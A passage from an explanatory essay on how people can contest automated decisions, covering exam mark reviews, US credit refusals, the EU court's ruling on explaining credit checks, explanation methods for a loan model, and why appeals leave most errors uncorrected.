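| Young people | 79% | 51% | 50% | 21% |
| Teachers | 94% | 72% | 56% | 20% |
| Head teachers | 98% | 85% | 49% | 34% |

Head teachers know the most about reviews and are also the most likely to call them unfair. They may have disagreed with marks that reviewers upheld, or they may resent results that reflect badly on their schools. Either way, telling people more about a right of appeal won't necessarily improve their opinion of it.

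### An American credit refusal

In the United States, a lender that turns down a consumer's application for credit must normally tell her within 30 days of receiving the completed application. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, it must either give its main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons have to be specific, so it isn't enough to say that her score was too low. If the lender used a credit report, it must also name the agency that supplied it. She can get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors, and the agency usually has 30 days to investigate.

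An applicant who is refused a loan has no general right to a second decision. If the credit reference agency deletes a stranger's debt from her file, the lender doesn't have to reopen her application. Many lenders will reconsider if asked, though, and she can apply again. She can also complain to a regulator, or sue if she thinks the lender broke the law, for example by discriminating. No tribunal will decide whether she deserved the loan, partly because nobody is entitled to a loan in the way people are entitled to a benefit.

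American lenders have the same duties whether or not a person made the first decision. This is a strength of the American approach, because a lender can't escape those duties by adding a clerk who approves every refusal, as it might try to under Article 22. In 2022 the federal consumer finance regulator said that lenders could not use the complexity of their models as an excuse for vague reasons. That was only guidance, but the rules themselves require specific reasons.

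Automation causes more trouble when the applicant asks for reconsideration. An employee who takes her call may see the same list of reasons she has and know no more than she does about how the model produced them. Unless he can consider new evidence and approve the loan himself, he can only repeat the refusal.

### What counts as a usable reason

In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice considered how much a company must explain about an automated credit check. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman in Austria a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria suggested that she was not creditworthy. She asked how the check had worked, and Dun & Bradstreet resisted, citing trade secrets.

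The court ruled that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into that result. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would meet this requirement, but telling her how different data about her would have changed the result might. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person can see. National law can't automatically put trade secrets ahead of the person's right to an explanation in every case.

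This right comes from the GDPR and concerns decisions that software makes alone. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions made by a person who relied on a high-risk AI system. Someone significantly affected can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only if the person believes the decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights, and only if no other EU law already gives her a right to such an explanation. It doesn't entitle her to a new decision. The article depends on the Act's list of high-risk systems, and the rules for those systems now start in December 2027, so it may be of little use before then.

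Neither law specifies how to find the main reason for a learned model's output, and there may not be a single one. Priya, the freelancer, was refused a loan because a model estimated her chance of default at 12%, above the lender's 10% limit. The lender could rerun the model with parts of her record changed.

| Missed payments | Heavy use of overdraft | Estimated chance of default |
|---|---|---|
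| No | No | 4% |
| Yes | No | 5% |
| No | Yes | 5% |
| Yes | Yes | 12% |

The two problems together add eight percentage points. If the lender starts from a clean record and adds the missed payments first, they account for one point and the overdraft for seven. If it adds the overdraft first, the figures are reversed. Shapley values, a widely used method, average over every possible order, which here gives each problem four points. This divides the eight points fairly, but telling Priya "four points for your overdraft" would mislead her, because using less of it would have lowered her estimate by seven.

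A sentence of the kind the Court of Justice had in mind would be more useful to her: "If you had used much less of your overdraft, we would have estimated a 5% risk and approved the loan." It would show her what to change, and the lender could confirm it by rerunning the model. A similar sentence about her missed payments would be equally true, but she can't go back and pay on time. The overdraft explanation still wouldn't show her that the model had no data on her new contract. For that, she needs a list of the data the lender used, which was also the kind of explanation that worked best in the FCA's experiment.

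Reasons are harder to produce for an essay marked by a neural network. Some methods highlight the words that seem to have influenced the mark, but Williamson warns that such explanations can be misleading. A language model can easily generate a paragraph justifying its mark, but the paragraph may have little to do with how the model produced the mark.

An exam board could instead ask an examiner to explain what mark the essay deserves under the mark scheme. The student would then learn whether her mark was right, which is probably what she most wants to know, though not how the software reached it. A benefits agency can do the same by applying the law to the claimant's circumstances. A lender can't do it so easily, because no mark scheme or statute determines whether Priya deserves a loan. If the model is the lender's only ground for refusing her, the lender has to be able to explain the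 model.

Binns and colleagues concluded that there may be no best style of explanation, at least for making decisions seem just. A better test of an explanation is whether people who receive a wrong decision use it to find the error.

### How many errors appeals correct

Appeals can leave most wrong decisions uncorrected, which weakens the argument that they make checking decisions beforehand unnecessary. Suppose an agency's software makes 100,000 decisions, and 3,000 of them wrongly go against the person. If 20% of those people appeal and 60% of the 600 appeals succeed, 360 errors are corrected. The other 2,640 people, or 88%, are left with a wrong decision.

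A better tribunal would not help much, because 2,400 errors would remain even if every wronged person who appealed won. If *a* is the share of wronged people who appeal and *s* is the share of those who succeed, appeals correct a proportion *a* × *s* of the errors, which cannot exceed *a*.

The agency could make the same system sound excellent. Suppose it refused 20,000 people, 17,000 of them correctly, and 2% of those 17,000 also appealed and lost. That adds 340 appeals, for a total of 940. The agency could then truthfully announce that fewer than 1% of its decisions led to an appeal and that it won 62% of the appeals, without disclosing that it had wrongly refused 3,000 people.

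Checking refusals before they take effect can reach far more of these people. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors, as in the earlier example, would find 1,800 of the 3,000 by reading all 20,000 refusals. At 10 minutes each, that would take about 3,300 hours, or a year's work for two to three full-time employees. Some of her changes would be mistakes, but if the agency lets her change only refusals, it would risk overpaying a few people rather than leaving more people with nothing.

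The 20% is invented, and the true figure is hard to find because nobody records who received a wrong decision and said nothing. The available statistics count appeals as a share of all decisions or refusals. In England, schools have challenged roughly one GCSE or A-level grade in 20 in recent summers, and between a fifth and a quarter of the challenged grades changed. Yet Ofqual estimated in 2018 that nearly half of history grades did not match senior examiners' marks. Many mismatches favoured the student, who had no reason to complain, and others fell within the range of reasonable disagreement. Even so, the number of challenges is a poor guide to the number of doubtful grades.

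Appeals are rarer still in American health insurance. KFF, a health research organisation, found that in 2023 people with plans from the federal insurance marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of the claims their insurers denied. Insurers upheld a little over half of the appealed denials. Many denials are correct or involve small sums, so this doesn't mean that 99% of wronged patients gave up, but it does suggest that 20% is optimistic.

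The people who appeal are also unlikely to be typical of those who received wrong decisions. In Ofqual's survey, two thirds of the public knew that exam results could be challenged, and only a third of those felt they had enough information about it. A student whose school follows the process closely is therefore better placed to appeal than one who has to rely on her parents. *Contestability on the Margins* (2024) studied how people in poor communities in the United States and India deal with refusals when no algorithm is involved. They faced serious barriers to contesting a decision and often relied on lawyers or charity workers to overcome them. If people need such help to appeal, appeals will correct fewer errors for those who can't find it.

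So appeals can't replace checks beforehand, at least where a wrong decision does serious harm. Even with those checks, people still need a way to appeal. A reviewer who reads Priya's file won't find her new contract, because the lender never asked about it. Only Priya can supply that fact, and she won't know it matters until the lender has refused her and told her why.

### What makes an appeal effective

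Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) look for lessons in administrative law, the law on how public bodies make decisions, in *Designing for Contestation*. The three routes described above suggest several lessons, though each route has weaknesses.

| | UK benefit award | GCSE or A-level mark | US loan refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does someone decide afresh? | Yes | No, a reviewer looks for errors | Only if the lender chooses |
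| Can they change the result? | Yes | Yes, if they find an error | Yes, but no duty to |
| Does the organisation have a deadline? | Not for the reconsideration | Yes | Yes, for giving reasons |
| Is the person protected while waiting? | Usually not for the disputed money | Partly, through faster reviews for university applicants | No |
| Does anyone correct similar cases? | Sometimes, after a major error | The board should look for them | No general duty |

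A fresh review matters more when software made the first decision, because there is no earlier human judgement for the reviewer to respect. Ideally, the reviewer would reach a view before seeing the software's result, to avoid simply following it. The reviewer also needs the power to change the result, or the claimant's explanation cannot affect it.

Deadlines should bind the organisation as well as the applicant. A claimant who is a day late can lose the right to appeal, but a department that takes three months over a reconsideration faces no penalty. One remedy would be for the department to pay the claimant the disputed amount from the day it misses its deadline until it decides.

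Agencies could protect people who appeal by waiting until the review is over before collecting a disputed debt or cutting an existing payment. Some people would then appeal only to delay a correct decision, and the agency might not get all of its money back, though it could limit the loss by dealing quickly with weak cases. An exam board can't hold a university place open, so students depend on a fast review and on the university's willingness to wait. A lender could keep its advertised rate available for a fortnight at little cost.

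In the worked example, correcting similar cases would reduce the remaining errors the most. Suppose 2,000 of the 3,000 errors came from one faulty rule and the rest had separate causes. If both kinds of error are appealed and overturned at the same rates, 240 of the 360 successful appeals will involve that rule. An agency that noticed the pattern could correct the other 1,760 cases without waiting for anyone to complain, and the remaining errors would fall from 2,640 to 880.

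However, the agency must be willing to notice the errors that appeals reveal. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard Australian benefit appeals, ruled in several Robodebt cases that averaging a person's annual income could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed against his rulings nor stopped averaging. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other claimants could not learn that people with the same kind of debt had won. The scheme continued for another two years.
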